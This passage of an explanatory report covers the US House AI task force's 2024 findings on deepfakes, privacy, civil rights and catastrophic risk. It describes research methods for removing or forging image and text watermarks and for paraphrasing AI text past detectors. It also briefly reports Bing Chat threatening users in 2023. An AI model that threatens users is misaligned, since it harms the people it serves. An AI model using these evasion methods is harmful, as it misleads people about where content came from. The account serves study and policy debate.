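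A bill that has not passed when a Congress ends must be reintroduced. The CREATE AI Act would then need a third introduction and a third committee vote, more than six years after Stanford proposed the research cloud. Beyer is well placed to reintroduce it because he co-chairs a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety and innovation and his party will control the committees. Obernolte, the bill's other main sponsor, will be in the minority.

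## Deepfakes, privacy and civil rights

The task force held separate sessions on content authenticity, privacy and civil rights, three areas where AI was already doing harm. Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, attended the session on content authenticity, or whether a picture, recording or text is genuine. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, attended the one on privacy. No academic attended the civil rights session.

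Feizi's research was among the work that most clearly influenced the report, of all the professors who met the task force's members. The privacy chapter shows little sign of Friedler's work, though the members cited her in a chapter on another subject. On civil rights, the members accepted much of what academics had shown about discrimination, but they heard it from advocates.

### How Feizi's team broke watermarks

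A *deepfake* is a realistic but fabricated image, video or recording, usually of a real person. To help people identify AI-generated images, the company behind an image generator can add a digital watermark, a pattern that its own software can find later, to every picture. In summer 2023 OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and other companies promised to develop watermarks.

That autumn, Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, tested whether watermarks survive a deliberate attack. All seven authors worked in Feizi's department. They studied two kinds of detector error. In *evasion*, the detector misses a watermark, which is what a forger wants. In *spoofing*, it finds a watermark in a picture that never had one. Someone could use spoofing to make an AI company look responsible for an obscene picture, or to persuade people that a genuine photograph is fake.

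The team's simplest attack covers a watermarked image with random noise and then uses an AI model to clean it up. The result looks almost the same as the original, but a faint watermark tends to disappear with the noise. The researchers proved that after this attack no detector can keep both kinds of error low. The evasion rate and the spoofing rate must add up to at least

$$1 - \mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}}\; W}{2\sqrt{2(1-\bar{\alpha})}}\right)$$

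*W* is the smallest average change that would turn a set of unmarked images into the watermarked set, so it is small for a faint watermark. The quantity ᾱ falls from 1 to 0 as the attacker adds more noise, and erf is a standard statistical function that rises from 0 to 1. A detector that guesses at random has error rates that add up to 1. The table shows the result for ᾱ = 0.5, with illustrative values of *W*.

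| Size of the change (*W*) | Lowest possible sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.05 |

A company that wants its watermark to survive must therefore change the picture more, which its customers may not like.

The team tried the attack on 100 photographs and watermarked copies of them. They measured each detector's *AUROC*, the probability that it gives a random watermarked image a higher score than a random unmarked one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The attack reduced the AUROC for some of the faint watermarks to less than 0.65.

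It did not work on TreeRing, a watermark designed by other researchers at Maryland that changes the picture much more. The team instead trained a classifier to tell watermarked images from unmarked ones, then looked for small changes that would fool it. Those changes also fooled the real detector, although the team had used no inside knowledge of how it worked. With no colour value altered by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, TreeRing's AUROC fell to 0.14, which means that its detector usually rated unmarked images as more likely to be watermarked than marked ones. StegaStamp, another strong watermark, failed only when the changes reached about 12, which people might notice.

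Spoofing was also fairly easy. The researchers had each system watermark a picture of pure noise, then blended that picture into ordinary photographs. Every detector became worse at telling which images its own system had marked, although RivaGAN's performance declined less than the others'.

Companies can also train software to recognise the flaws in fake images instead of using watermarks. Saberi and colleagues found a trade-off here as well. When they trained detectors on a standard collection of real and manipulated faces, the ones that tolerated more noise were worse at telling real faces from fake ones. Their mathematical analysis suggests that the trade-off worsens as fakes look more like real images, so better image generators should make these detectors less useful.

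The experiments were small and used published watermarking methods. A company might do better for a time by keeping its method secret, but secrecy offers little protection. According to the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, a team there built UnMarker, a tool that removes watermarks without any knowledge of how they work.

Feizi was more pessimistic in interviews than in the paper, which ends by calling a robust watermark difficult but "not necessarily impossible". Tech Brew (2023) noted the difference after he said he did not believe looking at an image would be enough. He may have been right about what would happen in practice, but the proof covers only faint watermarks. For strong ones, the team showed only that particular designs failed, so a better design might work.

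### The dispute over AI-written text

In an earlier paper, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Feizi's group used software that rewords sentences to get AI-written passages past several detectors, including one from OpenAI, and argued that reliable detection might be impossible.

Other researchers disagreed, according to the review of earlier work in *I Know You Did Not Write That!* (2023), a paper proposing a new text watermark. Chakraborty and colleagues argued that detection should always be possible with enough samples of the writing. Krishna and colleagues proposed a practical defence in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). The AI company would keep a copy of everything its model wrote and search those copies for anything close in meaning to a suspicious text. Paraphrasing preserves most of the meaning,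 so the search should still find a match. Feizi's group tested a detector of this kind and found that it caught almost all the AI text after one round of paraphrasing.

The defence requires the company to store what its customers generate, which raises a privacy concern. It also cannot cover an open-weight model running on someone's own computer.

Watermarks for text have much the same weaknesses as those for images. MIT Technology Review's *It’s easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (March 2024) describes how researchers at ETH Zürich worked out the approximate rules of a watermark by comparing a model's answers with ordinary writing. They could then remove the watermark about 85% of the time and forge it about 80% of the time.

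### What the members did with the evidence

In the chapter on content authenticity, the task force members wrote that people can easily remove or fake watermarks. They cited a Wired article about the Maryland experiments, which is also available from TRAILS as *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks*. TRAILS is a federally funded AI institute based at the University of Maryland, where Feizi works.

Feizi met the members, they cited an article about his work, and their finding matches what he had published a year earlier. Outsiders can document such a close connection for very few of the experts. Others had also made this argument. The article mentions an August 2023 paper by researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Carnegie Mellon, who had concluded that all invisible watermarks were vulnerable. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies image forensics, told Wired that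 this weakness was "well established".

The members' wording is closest to a remark in the same article by Ben Colman, the chief executive of Reality Defender, who said that watermarks can be "easily faked, removed, or ignored". His company sells deepfake detection software, so he had a commercial reason to say so. Whoever drafted the members' sentence may have taken its wording from Colman while relying on a professor for the evidence.

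Colman's word "ignored" points to a problem with the members' own position on open models. Someone who runs an open image generator on their own computer can usually switch off its watermark. The members had decided not to restrict such models, so a law requiring watermarks would mostly affect companies already willing to add them.

Task force members Anna Eshoo and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced a bill similar to that law in March 2024. It would have required AI developers to label generated content by technical means such as watermarks. In its report, the task force recommended a mixture of methods and said that no single technical solution was best. Feizi's evidence could have weakened support for the bill's approach, but the lack of an endorsement does not prove this, because the task force endorsed no specific bills on any subject.

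The mixture of methods is closer to what other academics in the article wanted. Farid thought a robust watermark could be "part of the solution" alongside other technologies. Tom Goldstein, a Maryland professor who had worked on watermarks, told Wired that a system could be worth having even if it caught only some fakes. Feizi doubted that watermarks were a good use of a company's resources and thought people might have to accept that nobody could reliably flag AI-generated images.

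Goldstein and Feizi disagreed mostly about who makes the fakes. Goldstein had in mind users who never try to remove the watermark, and Feizi had in mind people who want to deceive. If people post 1,000 AI-generated pictures and 900 come from the first group, a detector that catches those 900 is useful to a social media company that wants to label most of the AI-generated pictures it carries. But it will miss the 100 pictures meant to deceive, and viewers may trust those more because the detector found nothing.

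Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the digital rights organisation Center for Democracy and Technology, also attended the session. Her organisation had been working with companies and victims' groups on sexual images published without the subject's consent. She approached deepfakes as a question of what platforms owe victims, which technical work on watermarks does not address.

### The law on intimate images

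A woman who finds a fabricated sexual image of herself online knows without a detector that it is fake. She needs someone to take it down and, perhaps, a way to punish whoever made it. In the same chapter, the members recommended giving victims the tools they need, checking whether existing laws cover harmful synthetic content, and working out the responsibilities of developers, producers and distributors. They also advised Congress to leave "speculative harms" from synthetic content alone.

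Congress acted on this subject faster than on almost anything else in the report. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. The law makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including images made or altered with AI. Offenders face up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and up to three if the victim is a child. Websites and apps that host users' content had a year to set up a complaints system. They must now remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make a reasonable effort to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this part of the law.

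The act avoids the problem Feizi studied because it covers both genuine and fabricated images, so a platform does not have to decide which kind an image is.

The task force deserves little credit for the bill. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced it in the Senate in June 2024, and the Senate first passed it about two weeks before the task force published its report. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican who had been on the task force, cast one of the two votes against it.

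Academics had influenced this area of law long before 2024. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who is not among the experts in Appendix II, drafted an early model statute against publishing intimate images without consent, and many states later passed similar laws. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which she leads, supported the new criminal offence but had serious doubts about the removal system. Givens's organisation shared those doubts and warned the Senate that people could use false complaints to remove lawful material, since a platform with 48 hours to respond will often delete material before checking the complaint. Trump helped the critics' case somewhat in March 2025, when he joked to Congress that he would use the law himself.

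Two task force members, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Laurel Lee, have sponsored another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. The Senate passed it in 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The Senate passed it again in January 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced many sexualised images of real women.

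### Friedler's research and the privacy chapter

Friedler is better known for work on discrimination than on privacy. In 2015 she and four colleagues published a way of testing data for *disparate impact*, the legal term for a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group. US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule as a rough guide to this. If a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.6, and a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

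A lender can delete race from its data and still discriminate by race, because postcodes, shopping habits and other details may reveal it. Friedler and her colleagues proposed checking whether a computer could predict a person's race or sex from the rest of the data. If it could, an algorithm could use that data to discriminate without being given the person's race or sex. They also showed how to adjust the data to remove this information, with some loss of accuracy.

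In 2018 she co-authored a study of software that tells police where to patrol. The software learns from recorded crimes, but officers mostly record crimes where they patrol. The study showed mathematically that if one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime than another, the software can end up sending officers there nearly every time. The software could correct itself if it gave less weight to crimes that officers found where it had already predicted them.

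The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Friedler later helped write at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set out five protections:

- automated systems should be safe and effective
- algorithms should not discriminate
- people should have control over how organisations use data about them
- people should know when a system is making decisions about them, and why it reached its result
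- people should be able to reach a human who can put a mistake right

The Blueprint asked organisations to collect only the data they strictly need for a particular purpose, a principle known as data minimisation. It also asked for extra protection of data in areas such as health, work and education.

The privacy chapter of the House report recommends that Congress explore ways to give people access to data while protecting privacy, and make sure that privacy laws are general and do not single out particular technologies. The members accepted that AI could make privacy harms worse and that Americans often have little recourse when companies misuse their data, but neither recommendation would limit what companies collect.

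The recommendation on access would help researchers who need data about people, such as patient records, but it concerns how to share data safely and does not address whether a company should have collected it at all. Woodrow Hartzog, the privacy lawyer among the university experts, would probably have found both recommendations weak. He told a Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that transparency rules and efforts to reduce bias were only half measures, and that lawmakers had to be willing to ban some uses of AI.

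The failure of the American Privacy Rights Act may explain the members' caution better than anything they heard from experts. The bipartisan bill, proposed in April 2024, included data minimisation and protections against discrimination. In June its sponsors removed those protections, and civil rights groups objected. Some Republican leaders disliked the bill for other reasons, and the committee chair cancelled the vote on 27 June, minutes before it was due to start. The task force needed both parties' agreement, so it had little reason to reopen the argument six months later.

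Friedler's influence is clearest in the chapter on research and standards, where the members cited a 2023 paper she wrote with Ranjit Singh and three other researchers on the limits of *red-teaming*. Red-teaming means asking people to attack a system to find its faults, for example by trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making a weapon. Friedler and her colleagues argued that it works well when everyone can recognise a failure, but much less well for harms such as unfair lending, where no single answer is obviously wrong and the pattern shows up only across thousands of decisions. They wanted companies to combine it with outside audits and assessments of the effects on the public.

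The citation supported the members' view that methods for testing AI were immature. Frontier-model researchers had made the same point about tests for dangerous abilities, and Friedler's paper extended it to tests for discrimination. The members recommended better standards, which addresses part of her argument, but did not recommend mandatory audits.

### The civil rights session

The members heard from three people on civil rights. Maya Wiley leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a large coalition of advocacy groups, and used to be a professor at the New School in New York. Damon Hewitt leads the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Neil Chilson heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, used to be chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, and favours light regulation.

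In the chapter, the members conceded that people who use AI improperly can break the law and deprive Americans of important rights. Academics had produced much of the best evidence for this. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, then at MIT, and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Their error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were no higher than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition software from many developers and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and Black faces than for white ones. In January 2020 police in Detroit wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after facial recognition software matched his driving licence photograph to security footage of a thief.

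By 2024, Wiley and Hewitt could show that these harms were real without an academic present, by citing the research and describing the people affected. An academic would have been more useful on practical questions, such as how to measure discrimination in a particular system, since fairness measures that each seem reasonable can conflict with each other.

The chapter recommended keeping human oversight of important decisions, guarding against discriminatory uses of AI, equipping regulators, telling people when AI has affected a decision about them, and developing standards. These recommendations resemble the Blueprint much more than the privacy recommendations do, so the ideas closest to Friedler's appear in the chapter for a session she did not attend. Many other people were also promoting these ideas, and in March 2024 the White House budget office had already ordered federal agencies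 to adopt similar safeguards for their own use of AI.

### How civil rights groups responded

In the reactions that Iyer and Hendrix collected, Hewitt said that the members had underlined "what we've been saying for years". He wanted Congress to take up the AI Civil Rights Act immediately. The 2024 bill would ban discriminatory algorithms in areas such as housing and employment and require independent checks of algorithms before and after companies use them. His colleague Alex Ault warned Congress against writing "blank checks" for AI development while Black people and other communities of color bore the consequences.

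Other groups thought the members should have gone further. Willmary Escoto of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, was encouraged by the chapter but wanted companies to assess an algorithm's impact before using it. Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation, argued that preventing old forms of discrimination would not be enough, because AI systems can develop arbitrary biases that nobody detects. She also considered the lack of data minimisation to be AI's real "x-risk" (existential risk). Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute thought the members had described discrimination and harm to workers but offered few meaningful remedies.

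Alondra Nelson, a scholar at the Institute for Advanced Study who was a deputy director of the White House science office when it published the Blueprint, responded more favorably than most. She praised the members for finding common ground on privacy, worker protections and discrimination, but said Congress had mostly failed to act on AI.

The groups who criticised the remedies had a strong point about timing. Someone who loses a job or a flat because of an algorithm may never learn that one was involved, and so cannot use a rule that relies on complaints. Checking the system beforehand would help that person. The members' transparency recommendation deals with part of this problem but leaves the victim to discover the pattern. Chilson argues that a general duty to assess every system would burden many harmless ones, and that existing law already forbids discrimination whether or not a computer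 is involved.

That second argument depends on agencies enforcing the law, and federal policy has since moved away from disparate impact, the part that matters most for algorithms. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, and in December the Justice Department removed the concept from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Deliberate discrimination is still illegal, but an algorithm has no intentions, and the company using it may not know that it disadvantages anyone. Employees can still sue over disparate impact because Congress wrote that right into employment law in 1991.

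The same month as the Justice Department's change, Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat who had served on the task force, helped reintroduce the AI Civil Rights Act. The bill would outlaw discriminatory effects caused by algorithms, so the protection would not depend on an agency's rules.

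## Catastrophic risk weighed against present harms

The task force wrote at length about discrimination and deepfakes but very little about AI causing a catastrophe. It justified the difference with a rule that Congress should address "demonstrable" harms and leave speculative ones alone. Some academics had argued for a similar standard. Others thought it dangerous because the worst harms might leave no time to respond once demonstrated. The rule also gave Congress a reason to put off action on several harms that were already common, so academics on both sides of the dispute had grounds to object.

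### Counting words and recommendations

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that campaigned for laws against catastrophic AI risks, wrote in *CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force's Landmark Report* (2024) that the word "catastrophic" appears once in the task force's 273-page report, in a footnote. That footnote is probably the one citing *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, in which case the members never used the word in their own sentences.

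Word counts are a crude test, because a writer can discuss a nerve agent attack without calling it catastrophic. Counting recommendations is a little better. The table covers the four chapters that deal most directly with danger to the public. A recommendation counts as being about catastrophic risk if it concerns mass-casualty weapons or loss of human control, and as being about present harms if it concerns something people were already doing with AI in 2024.

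| Chapter | Present harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 5 | 0 |
| Privacy | 2 | 0 |
| Content authenticity | 3 | 0 |
| Open and closed models | 1 | 1 |

The tally leaves out the advice to keep monitoring open models, which could fit either column, and the advice to ignore speculative harms, which addresses no harm. The only entry under catastrophic risk is the recommendation to evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The Center for AI Policy also credited the members with supporting meaningful human control over nuclear weapons, and counting that would make the tally eleven to two.

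Those eleven recommendations are weaker than they first appear. The two on privacy would not limit what companies collect, and others would only have Congress examine a question. The members also admitted that they had not fully explored some subjects. Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action* lists export controls, election integrity, law enforcement and transportation among them. Police use of facial recognition had already led to wrongful arrests, so at least one of these gaps concerned a present harm.

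### The rule and its premises

In the chapter on content authenticity, the members advised Congress to address "demonstrable harms, not speculative harms". In the chapter on open models, they asked it to focus on demonstrable harms and physical threats. They did not set out the reasoning step by step, but it seems to depend on four premises:

- Restricting a technology has a cost, even when the restriction is sensible.
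- Lawmakers cannot predict how AI will develop, so a law against an imagined harm will probably miss its target.
- When a harm has already happened, lawmakers can see who suffered and check whether a remedy works.
- Congress will still have time to act after somebody demonstrates a harm.

Obernolte spoke about the downsides of restrictions when he launched the report. *The 119th Congress Should Listen to the 118th on AI*, from the technology industry association NetChoice, recounts his view that limiting AI's risks and keeping American leadership in innovation are in fundamental tension. The members also warned that it would be "unreasonable" to expect any law passed that year to be the last word on AI. Humility about predictions is sensible, and lawmakers usually write better laws after meeting victims than after reading scenarios.

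The premise about time is the weakest. Fabricated pornographic videos of celebrities spread on Reddit in 2017, but Congress did not make publishing such videos a federal crime until the Take It Down Act of 2025, even though nearly everyone agreed that the harm was real. The delay was unfair to victims of deepfakes, but Congress could still help later victims. If a harm happens once on a very large scale, a slow response may come too late to help.

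The members seem to have recognised this, because they did not apply the rule strictly. The Hill's *House task force releases sweeping end-of-year report on AI* describes them as urging Congress to focus on real harms while also evaluating CBRN threats. Nobody had shown that an AI system had helped to kill large numbers of people with a nerve agent or a virus, so asking for an evaluation was a precaution. So was supporting human control over nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Policy thought the members implicitly assumed that AI could never coach terrorists in making such weapons. That seems a little harsh, since the members would have had no reason to ask for an evaluation of a threat they considered impossible.

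### Testing the rule on two harms

Sexual deepfakes are the strongest case for the rule. The victim can point to the image, a court can identify the offence, and a platform can take the image down. Congress did not need to guess how image generators would improve. A broad law in 2017 regulating all synthetic media might have harmed film-makers more and helped victims less.

A pandemic that began with AI-assisted laboratory work would be a much harder case. Congress could infer little from the absence of earlier pandemics of this kind, because a dangerous system can work well for a long time before it fails. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell use the Challenger space shuttle to make this point in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke apart on its tenth flight in 1986, and those successes made it easier to neglect safety warnings.

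If each shuttle flight had a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would still be about 39% (0.9⁹). Nine successes were therefore weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. To estimate the risk, engineers had to study the parts, especially the rubber seals that failed in the cold.

A lot depends on what "demonstrable" means. The members did not define it, and each possible definition gives different results.

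| What would count as demonstrating the harm | Sexual deepfakes | Biased hiring software | AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A victim can prove what happened | Yes | Rarely | Only afterwards |
| Researchers find a pattern across many cases | Yes | Yes, if they can get the data | Only afterwards |
| Tests show that a system could contribute to it | Yes | Yes | Partly, and in advance |

The members' rule would have suited frontier models fairly well if they had accepted test results as a demonstration. Congress could then have treated a model's success at planning virus experiments as evidence before anyone became ill. But the members called AI cyberattacks "largely speculative" months after university researchers had published tests of an AI agent exploiting real security flaws, which suggests that by a demonstration they usually meant something closer to actual harm.

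### What researchers disagreed about

The academic position closest to the members' rule is narrower. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang and Alondra Nelson, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. As quoted by Casper and colleagues, the article said the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". A licence that can keep a product off the market is highly committal, much more so than a requirement to file a report. The members asked for evidence of harm but did not make this distinction.

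Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton had a more basic objection to acting on predictions. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they argued that an estimate of the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost all mental work) is not meaningful because there are no past cases to calibrate it against, so policymakers who act on one are relying on somebody's intuition.

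Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. *Science* published the 25-author paper in May 2024, while the task force was holding its sessions. They argued that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation", and noted that society had taken decades to confront climate change. They were also sceptical of reassuring test results, because a test cannot reliably rule out a dangerous ability.

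Like Tegmark, they therefore wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. As in aviation, companies would submit a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within acceptable limits. The government would set the limits and could hire outside experts to check the claims. They also proposed laws that take effect automatically when AI reaches a specified ability. Members of Congress who disagreed about how fast AI would improve could still pass such a law, because its strict requirements would apply only if the ability appeared.

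The *Science* paper argued that present and emerging risks often have similar causes and solutions. It mentioned misinformation and discrimination as harms that were already evident, and did not ask lawmakers to choose between present and future harms. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote both the *Science* paper and the article on evidence-based policy.

The first International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, called the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early on thin evidence may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, the danger may already have arrived and the measures may no longer work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) narrowed its scope to emerging risks at the frontier of AI, partly because uncertainty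 there is high. Bengio argued in his foreword that rigorous analysis is especially valuable under such uncertainty.

The dilemma can be put as a simple comparison. Let *p* be the chance that a disaster will occur without a new law, *L* the part of the loss that the law would prevent, and *C* the cost of the law. Acting early is worthwhile if

$$p \times L > C$$

The figures in the next table are invented. They assume a disaster that would cost $100 billion.

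| Measure | Cost | Loss it would prevent | Worthwhile if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers report their test results | $20 million | $10 billion | 0.2% |
| Developers need a licence | $20 billion | $50 billion | 40% |

Someone who has no idea whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 20% can still support the reporting requirement, but would need much better evidence to support the licence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper led by Bengio, makes the related point that people tend to dismiss unlikely events as unrealistic, even though one with very severe consequences can be as worrying as a likely one. But this reasoning can justify almost any measure if the possible loss is large enough. If the loss is human extinction, a probability close to zero is enough to justify even the licence, and the argument then depends entirely on a probability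 that nobody can check.

Casper and colleagues reached much the same conclusion by separating *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They conceded that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argued that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

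They listed 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and independent risk assessments. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted nine and partly adopted another five. The United States had one, its AI Safety Institute, and partial proposals for two more. The House members could have recommended several of the 15 without accepting any particular prediction about catastrophe.

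The objection that such rules are too burdensome is fairly weak for the largest companies, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to some of the most demanding measures. A more serious problem is that Casper and colleagues' plan deals mainly with how the government gets information, and reports are useful only if officials have the staff to read them and the authority to respond.

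### Who controls the evidence

Demanding proof also favours whoever holds the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could show that the behaviour had occurred but could not explain it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that people submit to federal agencies, describes a wider danger called information capture, in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit.

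Casper and colleagues compared recent calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's defence. They also took a sentence from the 2024 letter in which California House Democrats opposed the state's AI safety bill, put it beside statements by opponents of action on smoking and climate change, and asked readers to guess which was which. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

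The comparison is unfair in one important respect. By 1964 the US Surgeon General had concluded from a large body of research that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so the tobacco companies were disputing strong evidence. In 2024 there was no comparable body of evidence that AI would cause a mass-casualty attack, and the letter was right that little evidence existed.

Casper and colleagues criticized the lack of disclosure in the article by Bommasani and his co-authors. They wrote that five of its 17 authors, including Li and Liang, had ties to companies that regulation might affect and had not disclosed them in the article. The article's website later added a general note that several authors had other affiliations, without naming them. Such ties do not refute the article's argument, but a congressional aide reading it would have wanted to know about them.

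### Present harms that the rule left out

Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford, applied the same standard to discrimination, arguing that rules against AI bias were "a solution in search of a problem" because there was no massive evidence of such bias. The members did not go that far, since they accepted that AI could deprive people of their rights. But opponents of civil rights legislation can use a demand for demonstrable harm as easily as opponents of licences for frontier models.

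Some forms of discrimination are also easier to demonstrate than others. Casper and colleagues point out that developers can fairly easily find and reduce openly hostile statements about a group, but language models trained this way still show subtler prejudices in the words and ideas they associate with different people. A lawmaker who acts only on the clearest evidence will tend to address open insults and miss subtler harms, such as a slightly worse job reference.

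Privacy is harder still, because the damage from collecting someone's data may come years later or never be traceable. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered 8,185 people whose credit files wrongly suggested that they might be on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It allowed only the 1,853 whose files the company had sent to other businesses to sue for damages over the false alerts. The other 6,332 had the same false label in their files, but the court did not consider that a concrete harm. A legislature that follows a similar rule will have little reason to adopt the limits on data collection that the privacy scholars had asked for.

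The same applies to election deepfakes. The members dismissed speculative harms most directly in the chapter on content authenticity, although it deals with a technology that was already hurting people. Researchers could show that fabricated recordings of politicians existed in 2024, but showing that one had changed an election result would have been almost impossible because a voter's choice has too many causes.

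Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty, whose reaction Iyer and Hendrix collected, found a similar gap on competition. A few companies already dominated the supply of chips, data and skilled staff, but the task force left antitrust policy to an appendix as a subject for future work.

### How others judged the balance

Business groups were the happiest with the report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) welcomed findings that "closely align" with its own call for sector-specific, risk-based rules. SIIA, which represents software and information companies, strongly supported the report's balance between innovation and protection. The libertarian Reason Foundation, in *House task force seeks regulations that protect AI innovation*, took the members to mean that existing consumer protection, civil rights and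 safety laws could deal with discrimination and fraud. Neil Chilson, who had spoken at the civil rights session, was pleased that the members had rejected "alarmist 'AI doom' scenarios".

The Center for AI Policy praised the task force's members for supporting better standards and testing but expressed "serious reservations" about their neglect of catastrophic risk. It wanted a new federal agency, the Frontier AI Administration, that could make rules. Three weeks later, its *Hill Op-Ed* (2025) called preventing catastrophe the most crucial challenge of the time and concluded that Congress had "dropped the ball".

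Groups worried about present harms made a similar complaint. In the collection by Iyer and Hendrix, Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, objected to acting only after harm has occurred. She wanted transparency requirements and safety checks early in a product's development. She compared the task force members' caution with the government's failure to regulate social media more than 20 years earlier. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute thought the report was "heavily tipped in favor of AI adoption", even in industries where the benefits were unproven.

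Fazlullah was concerned about children and the Center for AI Policy about extinction, but both wanted developers to meet requirements before releasing a product. On that question they were closer to each other than to the task force's members. The dispute among researchers over whether catastrophic or present harms matter more can hide this agreement.

Two academics outside the task force, both quoted by Fox News, gave mostly favourable verdicts on the report. Vahid Behzadan, a computer scientist at the University of New Haven, said it balanced AI's economic potential with "legitimate safety concerns", but he wanted clearer priorities and more on working with allies. José-Marie Griffiths, the president of Dakota State University, thought it struck "the right tone". They are a very small sample, and neither was a prominent voice in the dispute over catastrophic risk.

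### California's academic report

In California, by comparison, scholars wrote the state's report themselves. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the state's AI safety bill, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked three scholars to advise the state. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed the bill; Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

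*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) appeared on 17 June 2025. Its 23 authors, 20 of whom listed a university post, included Liang, Song and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who is known for research on bias in facial recognition. Bengio, Narayanan and Helen Toner were among those who reviewed a draft, so the authors had advice from people who disagreed about catastrophic risk.

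The paper accepted the need for evidence but defined evidence much more broadly than the House members had. It described evidence-based policy as using "not only observed harms but also prediction and analysis", such as modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing (red-teaming). Medicine can insist on randomised trials because its science is mature, but the paper considered the science of testing AI too immature to support such a standard.

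They also addressed catastrophic risk directly. Without proper safeguards, they warned, powerful AI could cause severe and "in some cases, potentially irreversible harms". They acknowledged that experts disagreed about the probability and argued that California needed to prepare anyway. They recommended principles without endorsing a particular bill:

- Companies should publish more about their data, safety practices and testing.
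- The law should protect whistleblowers, and outside researchers who test models in good faith.
- The state should collect reports of harm after a model's release, as regulators do with medicines.
- Officials should be able to change the thresholds that decide which companies a rule covers.

These are mostly process rules of the kind that Casper and colleagues favoured. Bommasani had been lead author on the article they criticised, and this report partly addressed their criticism. He, Li, Chayes and Cuéllar also co-wrote a 2025 *Science* article on evidence-based AI policy. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites that article and proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, help researchers reach agreement on such questions.

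The comparison with the House has limits. Newsom asked for a report on generative AI, but the scholars concentrated on frontier models and left out the effects of AI on work and of data centres on the environment. The House members had to cover far more subjects and satisfy both parties. Newsom also chose the report's three leaders, and a different group of academics might have written a more or less cautious report.

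State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, revised a new bill, SB 53, to reflect the scholars' recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several dangers, such as help with making CBRN weapons or a model evading its developer's control.

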